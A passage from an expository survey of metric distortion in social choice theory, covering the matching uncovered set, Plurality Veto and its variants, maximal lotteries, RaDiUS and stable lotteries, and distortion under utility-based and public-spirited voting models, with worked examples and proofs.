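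If the set were empty, there would be a cycle of candidates in which each lacks a perfect matching against the next. For the weighted uncovered set, following a single vote share was enough to rule out such a cycle. Missing matchings are harder to follow around the cycle. By Hall's theorem, each one gives a group of voters on the left who are linked to fewer voters on the right than the group has members, and this group can change completely from one step to the next.

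Munagala and Wang proved that no such cycle exists with at most three candidates or at most three voters. They then checked all possible ballots for other small elections by computer.

| Candidates | Voters, up to |
|---|---|
| 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 |

Together with the proofs, this covers every election with at most 14 candidates and voters in total. Kempe checked up to four candidates by hand and up to seven by computer. Neither check found a counterexample, but small cases had misled people before. The conjecture that Ranked Pairs has a distortion of 3 holds with four candidates but fails with five.

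### Elections that look the same from every candidate

Munagala and Wang proved that the matching uncovered set is nonempty in elections with cyclically symmetric margins, where the candidates can be arranged in a circle so that rotating it by one place changes no vote share. Every candidate in such an election belongs to the set, so each has at most three times the minimum social cost.

The proof uses a test that depends only on the vote shares w(X, Y). Suppose G(A, B) has no perfect matching. By Hall's theorem, there are a left group and a right group that have no links between them and more than n members in total. We can therefore choose a number x such that the right group contains more than a share x of the voters and the left group more than 1 − x.

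For any candidate C, either the whole left group ranks C below B, or the whole right group ranks C above A, since otherwise C would provide a link. In the first case w(C, B) is below x, and in the second w(C, A) is above x, so x lies outside the interval from w(C, A) to w(C, B). Taking C to be A and then B shows that x lies between w(A, B) and w(B, A). So if the intervals of the other candidates cover everything between w(A, B) and w(B, A), no such x can exist, and there must be a perfect matching.

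Suppose the margins are cyclically symmetric and A loses to B. Starting from A, repeat the rotation that takes A to B until it returns to A, and let gⱼ be the share of voters who prefer the jth stop to A. The first stop is B, so g₁ = w(B, A). By symmetry, the share who prefer the last stop before A to A equals w(A, B), and the share who prefer stop j to B equals gⱼ₋₁. The interval for stop j therefore runs from gⱼ to gⱼ₋₁. The sequence starts at w(B, A) and ends at w(A, B), so for any x in between, some stop j has gⱼ ≤ x < gⱼ₋₁. The interval for that stop contains x, so no gap remains.

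The test does not always find a member of the set. Munagala and Wang give an election with 100 voters and four candidates in which A fails the test against B, B against C, C against D, and D against A, even though G(C, D) and G(D, A) have perfect matchings. No test based on margins can always find a member, because a margin rule could then elect that member and have a distortion of 3, below the lower bound of 3.18 for such rules.

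### One matching for all rivals

Gkatzelis and colleagues settled the conjecture in 2020 by proving something stronger. They showed that some candidate A always has a single pairing that works against every rival. In this pairing, every voter v has a partner v′ and likes A at least as much as v′'s favourite candidate. Since v′ likes that favourite at least as much as any rival B, it can serve as the link C against every B, and the same pairs form a perfect matching in every graph G(A, B). Their rule, Plurality Matching, elects a candidate for whom such a pairing exists.

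By Hall's theorem, A has such a pairing if every group of voters S passes the following test. The candidates whom at least one member of S ranks no higher than A, including A itself, must together have at least as many first-place votes as S has members. A group that fails this test is called a blocking group for A.

To prove that some candidate has no blocking group, Gkatzelis and colleagues suppose there is a counterexample and take one with as few voters as possible. For each candidate they pick a blocking group that contains no smaller one, and then consider the candidate A whose group X is the largest. They set aside X and all the candidates whom someone in X ranks no higher than A. The remaining election has fewer voters, so some candidate B has no blocking group in it. Everyone in X prefers B to A.

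The assumption that B has a blocking group in the full election then leads to a contradiction. Because X is the largest, with a suitable tie-break, the part of B's group inside X is smaller than X. That part does not block A, and all its members prefer B to A, so it does not block B. The part outside X does not block B because B has no blocking group in the smaller election, and the candidates left there have more first places than there are voters left. Together, the two parts pass the test, so the group does not block B.

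The smaller election has more first places than voters, so the induction works only if the lemma allows any weights on voters and candidates. With equal weights on all candidates, the lemma gives a different guarantee. There is a candidate such that, for any 30% of the ballots, at least 30% of the candidates each rank level with or below that candidate on at least one of those ballots. The same candidate meets this condition for every other percentage.

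### Plurality Veto

Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe gave a much simpler way to find such a candidate in *Plurality Veto* (2022). Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them first. The voters then take turns, each removing one point from their least favorite candidate who still has points. The last candidate with points wins.

To prove that the winner A has the required pairing, label each point with the voter who gave it. When voter v removes a point labelled v′, make v′ the partner of v. There are n points and n removals, so every voter gets a different partner. A still had points whenever a voter made a choice, so v likes A at least as much as v′'s favourite, the candidate who lost the point.

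Gkatzelis and colleagues use this seven-voter election to compare their rule with majority voting.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B, A, C, D |
| 3 and 4 | C, A, B, D |
| 5 and 6 | D, A, B, C |
| 7 | B, C, D, A |

B starts with three points, C and D with two each, and A with none. If the voters act in numerical order, voters 1 and 2 remove both of D's points, 3 and 4 remove two of B's, 5 and 6 remove both of C's, and voter 7 removes B's last point. B wins, although A is the Condorcet winner, beating every rival by four votes to three. A belongs to the matching uncovered set, but neither Plurality Veto nor Plurality Matching can elect A, because the winner under both rules must have at least as many first places as last places. A has no first places and one last place.

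The order in which voters act can decide the outcome. In the three-voter cycle, B wins if the order is 1, 2, 3, C wins if it is 3, 2, 1, and A wins if it is 3, 1, 2. No rule can treat all voters alike and all candidates alike without sometimes producing ties, as *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) notes. Under Kizilkaya and Kempe's rule in that paper, all voters reduce scores at the same time and rate, so the cycle ends in a three-way tie.

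*A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) links Plurality Veto to a vote-by-veto procedure that Moulin proposed in 1981. If we replace each candidate with as many copies as they have first-place votes, Plurality Veto amounts to the voters taking turns striking out copies.

Each voter names only a favourite and a veto, but nobody can choose a veto until everyone earlier in the order has done so. A million voters would need about a million rounds. Alternatively, voters can submit full rankings, which takes one round but much more work from each voter.

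In *Tree Plurality Veto*, Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026) found compromises between these extremes. Voters first name their favourites, and those with the same favourite form a group. The groups then merge in stages. At each stage, the members of a merged group rank only the winners of the groups that formed it, and Plurality Veto picks one of them. With r rounds, including the first, the cost ratio is at most 2r − 1. Suppose 100 candidates each have at least one first-place vote. With two rounds, every voter ranks all 100 in the second, and the ratio is at most 3. With three rounds, each voter ranks ten candidates in the second round and ten in the third, and the ratio is at most 5.

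Each stage adds 2 to the factor because the optimum B may not be among the options. For a voter v with partner v′, the distance from v to the stage's winner is at most

$$d(v,B)+d(v',B)+d(v',T),$$

where T is the option that v′ likes best. If B were an option, the last term would be at most d(v′, B). Without B, it is still at most the distance from v′ to the winner of v′'s own group in the stage before. The total over all voters is therefore at most twice B's cost plus the earlier winners' cost, which is bounded by the factor reached so far.

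### Voters with a clear favourite

Both the matching uncovered set and Plurality Matching guarantee a factor of 3 for all distances, but their guarantees differ when voters are much closer to their favourite than to anyone else. Anshelevich and Postl call distances α-decisive, for a number α between 0 and 1, if every voter's distance to their favourite is at most α times their distance to any other candidate. All distances satisfy this when α = 1, while α = 0 means that every voter is at distance 0 from their favourite, as when the members of a club choose one of themselves.

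For α-decisive distances, Plurality Matching has a distortion of at most 2 + α. Suppose v has partner v′. If v′'s favourite is the optimum B, then v likes A at least as much as B and pays nothing extra. Otherwise v′ is at most α·d(v′, B) from that favourite, and

$$d(v,A)\le d(v,B)+(1+\alpha)\,d(v',B).$$

Adding this up over all voters gives 2 + α. The argument uses only the pairing, so the bound also holds for Plurality Veto.

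This argument does not apply to the rest of the matching uncovered set, because the linking candidate there need not be anyone's favourite. In an example by Gkatzelis and colleagues with three voters, five candidates and α = 0, candidate A belongs to the set but has 2.5 times the social cost of C.

| Voter | Ranking | Distance to A | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, E, C, A, D | 2 | 1 |
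| 2 | C, D, B, A, E | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | D, A, C, B, E | 1 | 1 |
| Social cost | | 5 | 2 |

The perfect matching in G(A, C) pairs voter 1 on the left with voter 2 on the right through E, whom nobody ranks first. Voter 1 is at B, one unit from E, so the link gives no better bound than it would for less decisive voters. Plurality Matching rejects A because voter 2 ranks only E below A and so has no partner.

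Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner has a similar problem. Suppose there are 100 candidates, including A and B, which are two units apart. Two voters are at A and 98 are at B. Another 98 voters each share a point with a different one of the other candidates, one unit from both A and B, so they may all rank A above B. A then beats B by 100 votes to 98 and ties with every other candidate, so if ties count in A's favour, A is the only Condorcet winner. A's social cost is 294 and B's is 102, a ratio of 2.88, whereas Plurality Matching guarantees a ratio of at most 2.

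| Rule | Distortion for α-decisive distances | With 100 candidates and α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality Matching | at most 2 + α | at most 2 |
| Any deterministic rule, m even | at least 2 + α − 2(1 − α)/m | at least 1.98 |
| Any member of the matching uncovered set, m ≥ 5 | at least 2.5 + α/2 | at least 2.5 |
| Any member of that set, or any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner | at least 3 − 4(3 + α)/(m + 2 + mα) | at least 2.88 |

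The last bound approaches 3 as the number of candidates grows, whatever α is. For general distances, a rule can elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, use Plurality Veto otherwise, and still guarantee a factor of 3. A club that elects one of many candidates from among its members must choose between respecting majorities and getting the lower guarantee on total distance.

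## Drawing the winner by lot from the uncovered set

The distortion of a randomized rule is the worst-case ratio of its winner's expected social cost to the lowest social cost of any candidate. The adversary who picks the distances knows the lottery but not the draw. In a tied vote between two candidates, a coin toss lowers the distortion from 3 to 2.

Few people would want to choose a president by lot, but Charikar and colleagues point out that real elections often break ties this way and that some citizens' assemblies draw their members at random. The probabilities can also be shares, for instance of a budget divided among candidate projects.

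### Majority votes alone

A C1 maximal lottery draws a candidate at random so that, for every candidate Z, the candidate drawn is at least as likely to beat Z as to lose to Z. It is a best randomized strategy in the game that defines the bipartisan set, where two parties each put forward a candidate and a majority vote decides between them.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the lottery draws them with probabilities a, b and c. Only C beats A and only B loses to A, so c must be at least b. Similarly, comparing with B gives a ≥ c, and comparing with C gives b ≥ a. All three probabilities are therefore 1/3.

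The lottery draws only from the uncovered set, so the winner's social cost is at most three times Z's if the winner beats Z, and at most five times Z's otherwise. If the lottery draws Z itself with probability z, at least half of the remaining probability belongs to candidates who beat Z. The expected ratio is then at most

$$4(1-z)+z = 4-3z.$$

Frank and Lederer (2024) proved this bound of 4 in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* and showed that no majority-only lottery can guarantee less. The corresponding bound for deterministic majority-only rules is 5.

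The lower bound uses an odd number m of candidates in a circle, where each beats the (m − 1)/2 candidates that follow it. Each candidate reaches those by one arrow and the rest by two. For any lottery, the expected number of arrows from the winner to the optimum Z, averaged over all possible Z, is 3/2 − 3/(2m), so for some Z it is at least that large.

In the line election that reached a factor of five, each arrow between Z and a candidate adds the full 2 to that candidate's cost ratio. Z is at 0, the candidates one arrow from Z are at 2, and those two arrows away are at −2, so their cost ratios are 1, 3 and 5 respectively. As before, a small extra group of voters equally far from every candidate breaks the ties, and by McGarvey's theorem their rankings can be chosen to break them in the direction the tournament requires. The distortion is therefore at least 4 − 3/m, which is 3.4 with five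 candidates and 3.97 with 101.

For a fixed number of candidates, the C1 maximal lottery is not always the best. If we replace one member of a three-way cycle with another three-way cycle, the lottery gives 1/3 to each of the two outer candidates and 1/9 to each of the three inner ones. If an inner candidate is the optimum, the lottery's expected ratio can get arbitrarily close to 3.67. Frank and Lederer's better rule for small elections picks the lottery that minimizes the expected number of arrows to its farthest rival. They confirmed by computer that this rule achieves a ratio of 4 − 3/m for every odd number of candidates m up to nine.

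### Lotteries from margins

In the margin version of the game, two players each choose a candidate, and the player whose candidate a random voter prefers wins. If both choose the same candidate, each wins with probability one half. An optimal randomized strategy is called a maximal lottery, or C2 maximal lottery. It wins with probability at least one half against any fixed candidate, and it always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one.

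In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each candidate a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 101-voter election, A beats C and C beats B by one vote each, while B beats A by 99. The lottery elects C with probability 99/101, and A and B with probability 1/101 each. The winner's expected social cost is 152, which is 2.92 times the lowest social cost, B's 52. In the three-voter cycle the margins are equal, so each candidate again has probability 1/3.

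Charikar and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries have a distortion of 3. Their proof again divides the candidates into those near the optimum B and those far from it. Let q be the probability that the lottery draws a far candidate, and let F be a random draw from the far candidates. The distortion is at most 3 if, for every such division, q times the expected share of voters who rank the whole near group above F is at most the share who rank some far candidate above B.

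A random voter prefers N to F with probability exactly one half, since otherwise a player could beat the lottery by drawing only from the group with the advantage. The first quantity is therefore at most q/2. Now let f be the probability that a random voter prefers F to B. A voter who prefers N to B must prefer N to F or F to B, so the probability of preferring N to B is at most 1/2 + f. The lottery does at least as well as B, which means

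$$\frac12 \le qf+(1-q)\left(\frac12+f\right)=f+\frac{1-q}{2}.$$

So f is at least q/2, and at least that share of voters rank some far candidate above B. If the lottery never draws a near candidate, comparing it with B alone gives the same result.

Goel and colleagues showed that no lottery based only on pairwise margins can guarantee an expected cost ratio below 3 for every number of candidates. If all pairwise votes among m candidates are ties, the lottery gives some candidate B a probability of at most 1/m. The ties can come from two equal groups of voters with opposite rankings, one with B first and the other with B last. If the first group is at B and two units from every other candidate, and the second group is one unit from all candidates, then each of the others costs three times as much as B, and the expected ratio is at least 3 − 2/m.

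### RaDiUS

The simplest randomized rule picks a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite. With n voters, its distortion is 3 − 2/n. Suppose each of 100 voters is one unit from a favourite of their own and from a common second choice Z, and three units from everyone else's favourite. Z has a social cost of 100, and each favourite has a social cost of 298, which is 2.98 times as high, although 99 of the 100 voters prefer Z to any given favourite. Any rule that elects only voters' first choices does as badly in this example.

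RaDiUS, short for Random Dictatorship on the (Weighted) Uncovered Set, first removes candidates like these. Charikar and colleagues define it in three steps:

1. Choose a threshold β between 1/2 and 1, and compute the weighted uncovered set for it.
2. Draw a voter at random.
3. Elect that voter's favourite among the members of the set.

In the example with 100 voters, the weighted set contains only Z for any threshold up to 99%, so RaDiUS elects Z. In the 101-voter election with a threshold of 60%, the set is {B, C}. Fifty voters prefer B and 51 prefer C, so the expected social cost is 102.5, or 1.97 times the minimum.

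The rule needs only the margins and one voter's ranking. A threshold near 1 removes almost no candidates, so the rule is close to electing a random voter's favourite. When the threshold is near one half, the set is almost the ordinary uncovered set.

### Why the two rules fail on different elections

Maximal lotteries do worst in close races. In the earlier two-candidate race, where 51 of 101 voters slightly prefer W to X, the maximal lottery elects W, whose social cost is 2.96 times that of X. RaDiUS keeps both candidates and elects the one a random voter prefers, so its expected social cost is 1.99 times that of X.

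RaDiUS can fail when a large majority prefers someone else to the optimum. The following election has 100 voters and 62 candidates: B, K and sixty others who are each the favourite of one voter.

| Voters | Ranking | Distance to B | Distance to K | Distance to own favourite | Distance to each other favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | B, the sixty favourites, K | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 60 | own favourite, K, B, the other favourites | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

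The total cost is 60 for B, 140 for K and 258 for each favourite. Suppose the threshold is 59.5% and the voters divide about evenly between any two favourites. B is outside the weighted set because 60% prefer K to B. Every favourite is inside because 41% prefer it to K and 60% prefer K to B. The 40 voters at B all rank K last, so every voter's top choice within the set is one of the sixty favourites. RaDiUS therefore elects a candidate with 4.3 times the minimum social cost. The maximal lottery elects K, the Condorcet winner, whose social cost is 2.33 times the minimum.

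This example works only for thresholds between 59% and 60%. At higher thresholds the set is {B, K} and the expected ratio is 1.8, while at lower thresholds the set contains only K. If the rule draws its threshold at random, an adversary cannot tailor an example to a single value in this way.

Charikar and colleagues turned this into a bound below 3. Measure distances in units of twice the voters' average distance to B, and let α(β) be the smallest t for which fewer than a share β of the voters are more than t/2 from B. Any candidate whom at least a share β prefers to B is then within α(β) of B, because at least one of its supporters is within α(β)/2 of B and no farther from the candidate. They prove that the distortion is at most 1 + 2L, where

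$$L_{\text{maximal}} \le 1-\int_{1/2}^{1}\alpha(\beta)\,d\beta, \qquad L_{\text{RaDiUS}} \le \beta+(1-\beta^2)\,\alpha(\beta).$$

A large α improves the first bound and worsens the second. The maximal lottery's distortion can come close to 3 only if nearly half of the voters are very close to B. Any candidate who beats B with clearly more than half the votes then has a supporter among these voters, so that candidate must also be close to B. RaDiUS does well in this case.

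The mixture runs the maximal lottery with probability p of about 0.552. Otherwise it runs RaDiUS with a random threshold β between 0.5 and 0.876, drawn with density proportional to 1/(1 − β²). With these weights, the terms containing α cancel, whatever the distances are. The resulting bound on the distortion is 2.753. This was the first proof that some voting rule has a distortion below 3 by a fixed amount.

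The same paper gives a simpler rule, the Random Consensus Builder, which goes through a random voter's ranking from the bottom up. Each candidate it reaches eliminates any higher-ranked candidates whom it beats by at least the threshold share, and the last candidate it reaches wins. This winner is always in the weighted uncovered set. Mixing the rule with maximal lotteries gives a distortion of at most 2√2, or about 2.83.

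### Lower bounds without the uncovered set

The bound of 2.753 stood for more than three years. In August 2026, Ye and Fabian Frank independently lowered it to 5/2, Frank in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026). Both kept the maximal lottery but replaced RaDiUS with the form of Plurality Veto in which all voters reduce scores at the same time. Their version elects each candidate with probability proportional to the candidate's average score during the process.

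The mixture uses the veto rule half the time and the maximal lottery the other half. In a large election with a very close race between two candidates, the veto rule has an expected ratio of about 2 and the maximal lottery about 3, so the mixture cannot guarantee an expected ratio below 5/2.

Later that summer, stable lotteries, which Simultaneous Lottery Veto also uses, made mixing unnecessary. When a random voter compares any one challenger with k draws from a stable k-lottery, the challenger wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). A stable 1-lottery is a maximal lottery, and as k grows, drawing the winner from a stable k-lottery approaches electing a random voter's favourite. If W and X are the only candidates and 60% of the voters prefer W, the maximal lottery always elects W, the stable 2-lottery elects W 80% of the time, and a random voter's favourite is W 60% of the time.

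A stable lottery chooses the winner with one draw. Cai and colleagues proved that the distortion is 7/3 for both k = 2 and k = 3. The winner's extra cost cannot be bounded voter by voter, because the bound fails for voters very close to the optimum, so they add a correction to each voter's inequality. The correction compares that voter's favourite among k + 1 draws with a single draw. Averaged over all voters, the favourite of k + 1 draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so the corrections cancel.

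Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, made the number of draws random, with possible values 1, 2, 9 and 10. He also proved that no fixed distribution for the number of draws can guarantee a distortion below 2.136, and Cai and colleagues cite a version of his work with an upper bound of about 2.136. Cai and colleagues replace the number of draws with a general function that weights each part of a voter's ranking. Their lottery has a distortion of at most 2.1248, and they show that no function of this kind can get below 2.1232.

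Shah obtained his proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol and checked them himself. Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

None of the proofs since the 2.753 bound uses the uncovered set. RaDiUS needs it to remove candidates whom a large majority would reject for someone else. A stable lottery doesn't need it because the lottery must hold up against any challenger, so a candidate who is easy to beat gets little or no probability.

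Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved that no randomized rule can guarantee a factor below about 2.1126, disproving an earlier conjecture that the best possible factor was 2. The lower bound rises towards this figure as the number of candidates grows. According to MathWorld's *Metric Voting Distortion*, the bound is exact for three candidates, but the best possible factor is unknown for four or more. Lin and Wang summarise the randomized results by the information each rule uses, and the table lists them beside the deterministic ones.

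| What the rule sees | Best deterministic guarantee | Best randomized guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter's favourite | grows with the number of candidates | 3 |
| Majority winners | 5 | 4 |
| Margins | between 3.18 and 3.83 | 3 |
| Shares for every three candidates | between 3 and 3.83 | 7/3 |
| Full rankings | 3 | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

### Lotteries over two candidates

A lottery over many candidates is hard to explain and audit, and it may give some probability to people whom most voters would not accept. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, proved that a lottery over two candidates can guarantee distortion below 3 if their probabilities may be unequal. Their proof guarantees only an extremely small improvement, and no lottery over two candidates can guarantee distortion below 7/3.

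They have a much better bound for elections with a popular candidate. If a share r of the voters rank P first, some lottery over two candidates has a distortion of at most

$$3-\frac{2r^2}{1-r+r^2},$$

which is 2.85 when r is a quarter and 7/3 when it is one half.

With r = 1/2, the lottery elects P with probability 2/3 and otherwise elects Q, the winner of a veto process that ignores the first places of P's supporters and counts all other first places twice. Let S be the part of the optimum's social cost that falls on P's supporters, and T the part that falls on the other voters. P's social cost is at most 2S more than the optimum's, because P's distance from the optimum is at most twice the average distance of P's supporters from it, and only the other half of the voters can be worse off with P. By the pairing argument for Plurality Veto, Q's social cost is at most 4T more than the optimum's.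 The expected extra cost is at most (2/3)·2S + (1/3)·4T = (4/3)(S + T), which is 4/3 of the optimum's social cost.

### The median voter

For the median cost, no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 5, but Anshelevich and Postl reach 4 with a lottery over the uncovered set. Their rule, Uncovered Set Min-Cover, chooses the probabilities so that no candidate beats others whose probabilities add up to more than half. They use linear programming duality to show that such probabilities always exist.

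Let b be the lowest median cost, and B the candidate who has it. An uncovered candidate who beats B has a median cost of at most 3b, and one who loses to B has a median cost of at most 5b. The second case has probability at most one half, so the expected median cost is at most 4b. In elections without ties, a C1 maximal lottery also meets both requirements, so it guarantees a factor of 4 for both the social cost and the median cost. Anshelevich and Postl show that no lottery can guarantee a factor below 3 for the median cost, even when everyone is on a line.

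The lotteries whose bounds on social cost are lower can be arbitrarily bad for the median voter. In the election that made the golden-ratio set's median cost ratio unbounded, 60% of the voters are at B and the rest are halfway between B and a rival. Choosing a random voter's favourite elects the rival 40% of the time, and the stable 2-lottery elects the rival 20% of the time.

### Average performance

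These bounds describe the worst election for each rule. To see how the rules do on less extreme ballots, Frank and Lederer generated elections from 14 random models, with 5, 10 or 15 candidates and 11 to 201 voters. For every lottery, they calculated the highest expected cost ratio over all distances that fit the ballots, so the results still assume the worst possible distances.

Frank and Lederer tested five rules, and the average ratio was usually between 2 and 2.5 for all of them. The mixture of maximal lotteries and RaDiUS usually did best, with an average ratio between 2 and 2.15 in nearly every model. C1 and C2 maximal lotteries performed almost identically, although their worst-case ratios are 4 and 3 respectively. Choosing a random voter's favourite was clearly worse when the voters' opinions had some structure, for instance when voters and candidates were random points in a cube.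 Frank and Lederer suggest that such elections often have a strong compromise candidate, whom a rule based on first choices cannot identify.

The results were much the same with real rankings of the most popular songs on Spotify in different countries, with one election for each day of 2017. Typically, 40 to 50 countries acted as voters and ranked about 20 songs. Choosing a random country's favourite often did significantly worse than the other rules, and the RaDiUS mixture was only slightly better than the maximal lotteries.

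The choice of rule matters least when every voter's ranking is completely random. With very many voters, all rankings are then about equally common. Pick a candidate B, put everyone who ranks B first at B and the other voters one unit away, and put all other candidates two units from B. The average distance to B is 1 − 1/m. Any other candidate costs the same as B for the half of the voters who prefer it to B, and two units more for the other half, so its cost ratio is

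$$1+\frac{1}{1-1/m}=2+\frac{1}{m-1}.$$

With these distances, a lottery that gives every candidate the same probability has an expected ratio of exactly 2. No lottery can do better, because some candidate always has probability at most 1/m. Frank and Lederer prove that the average distortion of every "reasonable" rule approaches a value within a fixed range as the electorate grows. With 15 candidates, that range is only 2 to 2.07.

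Frank and Lederer conclude that maximal lotteries are a good choice in practice, because they lose little on average and satisfy other principles that voting theorists value, such as always electing a Condorcet winner when there is one. The experiments predate the bounds of 2026, so they do not show whether stable lotteries would do noticeably better on ordinary ballots. Unlike a maximal lottery, a stable 2-lottery may elect the loser of a two-candidate race if the winner has less than two thirds of the vote.

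## Voters whose utilities do not come from distances

Every bound on social cost so far assumes that voters and candidates are points in a metric space. This assumption can fail even when the options are places on a map. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, point out that a resident may prefer a facility on the way to work to one closer to home, or that the burden of a trip may grow faster than its length.

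*The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced distortion in a model that predates the distance-based one. Each voter v assigns each candidate X a utility u(v, X) ≥ 0 and ranks candidates with higher utility first. The social welfare of X is the sum of all voters' utilities for X. The distortion of a rule is the largest possible ratio of the highest social welfare of any candidate to the social welfare of the winner.

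Without a limit on the utilities, no deterministic rule has finite distortion. Suppose 50 voters prefer A, 50 prefer B, and the rule elects A. A's supporters may have utility 1 for A and 0 for B, while B's supporters have utility 0 for A and an arbitrarily large utility for B. Researchers usually prevent this by requiring each voter's utilities to add up to one. This is unnecessary with distances because, as Shah explains, the metric already puts all voters on the same scale.

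### Everyone's second choice

Even with this requirement, the uncovered set guarantees nothing. Suppose 300 voters form three equal groups with different favourites, and everyone ranks W second.

| Voters | Ranking | Utility for A | Utility for B | Utility for C | Utility for W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A, W, B, C | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | B, W, C, A | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | C, W, A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
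| Social welfare | | 99 | 99 | 99 | 3 |

W beats each rival by 200 votes to 100, so it is the Condorcet winner and the only uncovered candidate. But A has 33 times W's social welfare, and if each voter's utility for W is 0.001, the ratio is 333. Every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, including the Copeland rule, therefore has unbounded distortion in this model. The Borda rule also elects W.

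When voters' costs are distances, the lemma on vote shares limits W's social cost to twice that of any rival on the same ballots. A voter located at A is as far from W as A is, so this voter can't dislike W by an arbitrary amount. The supporters of B and C rank W above A, so each of them is at least half as far from A as W is. If W is far from A, then two thirds of the electorate are also far from A. Utilities that only have to add up to one don't link voters in this way, so A's supporters can have zero utility for every other candidate, whatever utilities the other voters have.

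Some of the difference comes from counting gains instead of losses. If a voter's loss is one minus their utility, the losses in this election satisfy the triangle inequality. W's total loss is 297 and A's is 201, a ratio of only 1.48. A's total loss is large because two thirds of the voters get no utility from it, but its total utility is far higher than W's.

### Deterministic rules

Plurality is close to the best deterministic rule here, although its bound on social cost grows with the number of candidates. With n voters and m candidates, the plurality winner has at least n/m first-place votes. A voter's utility for their favourite is at least 1/m, so the winner's social welfare is at least n/m². No candidate's social welfare exceeds n, so the distortion is at most m². Caragiannis and Procaccia proved in 2011 that plurality's distortion is of order m². With fewer voters than candidates,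 the order is mn, according to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025).

A larger version of the W election shows that no deterministic rule can do better than order m². Let m − 1 equal groups have different favourites, with W second on every ballot. If the rule elects W, the ratio can be unbounded. If it elects A, A's supporters may value all candidates equally, while every other voter's utility is divided evenly between their favourite and W. W then has

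$$1+\frac{m(m-2)}{2}$$

times A's social welfare, which is 41 times with ten candidates. Plurality guarantees a factor of 100 in that case.

Plurality Veto, which achieves the best possible factor of 3 for distances, does not elect W in the four-candidate election because no voter ranks W first. Adding three voters can make it elect W. Suppose 99 voters rank A first and B last, 99 rank B first and C last, and 99 rank C first and A last, all with W second. The three added voters rank W first, and each ranks a different rival last. A, B and C each have 99 first places and 100 last places. Plurality Veto's winner must have at least as many first places as last places, so it elects W. If the three added voters value all candidates equally and the others care only about their favourites, W's social welfare is 0.75 and A's is 99.75, a ratio of 133. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah use elections of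 this kind to show that the ratio grows with the number of voters.

### Lotteries

Randomization helps much more here than with distances. It lowers the distortion from order m² to order √m, a result that grew out of *Optimal Social Choice Functions* by Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues. With probability 1/2, their Harmonic Rule elects a candidate uniformly at random. Otherwise, it picks a random voter and elects the candidate that voter ranks k-th with probability proportional to 1/k.

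Let B be the best candidate, with social welfare S. A voter who ranks B k-th has at least as much utility for each of the k − 1 candidates above B, so their utility for B is at most 1/k. On tails, the rule therefore elects B with probability at least S/(nH), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. On heads, the expected social welfare is n/m, because all the utilities together add up to n. Overall, the expected social welfare is at least

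$$\frac{S^2}{2nH}+\frac{n}{2m}\;\ge\;\frac{S}{\sqrt{mH}}.$$

The last step holds because the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The distortion is therefore at most √(mH), which is 5.4 with 10 candidates and 22.8 with 100.

When m is a square number, no lottery can guarantee a ratio of best to expected social welfare below √m/2. Suppose there are 100 candidates and ten equal groups of voters, each with a different favourite. At least one of these favourites wins with probability at most 1/10. Its supporters may value no other candidate, while all other voters value all candidates equally. The best social welfare is then 0.109n, but the lottery's expected social welfare is at most 0.019n, so the ratio is at least 5.7.

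The Harmonic Rule's bound exceeds this order only by the slowly growing factor √H. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) removes this factor with a relative of the stable k-lotteries from the previous section, but stable k-lotteries also work. If we draw k = √m candidates from a stable k-lottery, a random voter prefers B to all of them with probability at most 1/(k + 1). Otherwise, the voter's utility for B is at most the sum of their utilities for the k draws. Therefore S is at most kE + n/k, where E is the expected social welfare of a single draw. A rule that uses one such draw half the time and a uniformly random candidate otherwise has expected social welfare of at least S/(2√m), so its distortion is at most 2√m. This improves on the Harmonic Rule's bound only when there are more than 30 candidates.

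For a given set of ballots, a computer can find the lottery with the lowest distortion. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this calculation by showing that the worst case can be found by considering only cases where each voter's utility is divided equally among their top r candidates. The number r may differ between voters. These cases are enough because any utilities that fit a ranking and add up to one are a weighted average of such equal splits.

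For the election with W, the best lottery elects W with probability 5/23 and each of the others with probability 6/23. Its distortion is 23/11 (about 2.09). The best deterministic choice is A, B or C, with a distortion of 19/3 (about 6.3). Ebadian and colleagues also computed exact worst-case factors, for elections with up to five candidates, for rules that elect each candidate with probability proportional to its points. These factors are much lower than the general bounds, and different rules come out best.

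### Voters who care about others

Voters may also consider what is good for everyone. In the model of Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, a voter ranks candidates by

$$(1-\gamma)\,u(v,X)+\gamma\,\frac{SW(X)}{n},$$

where SW(X) is the social welfare of X and γ is the voter's public spirit, a number between 0 and 1. Utilities no longer have to add up to one.

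Suppose a share p of the voters ranks A above B, and every voter's public spirit is at least γ > 0. Write a and b for the average utilities of A and B. Each voter who ranks A above B satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\,u(v,A)+\gamma a\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,u(v,B)+\gamma b\;\ge\;\gamma b.$$

We add this up over those pn voters, whose utilities for A total at most na, and get

$$SW(B)\le\left(1+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma p}\right)SW(A).$$

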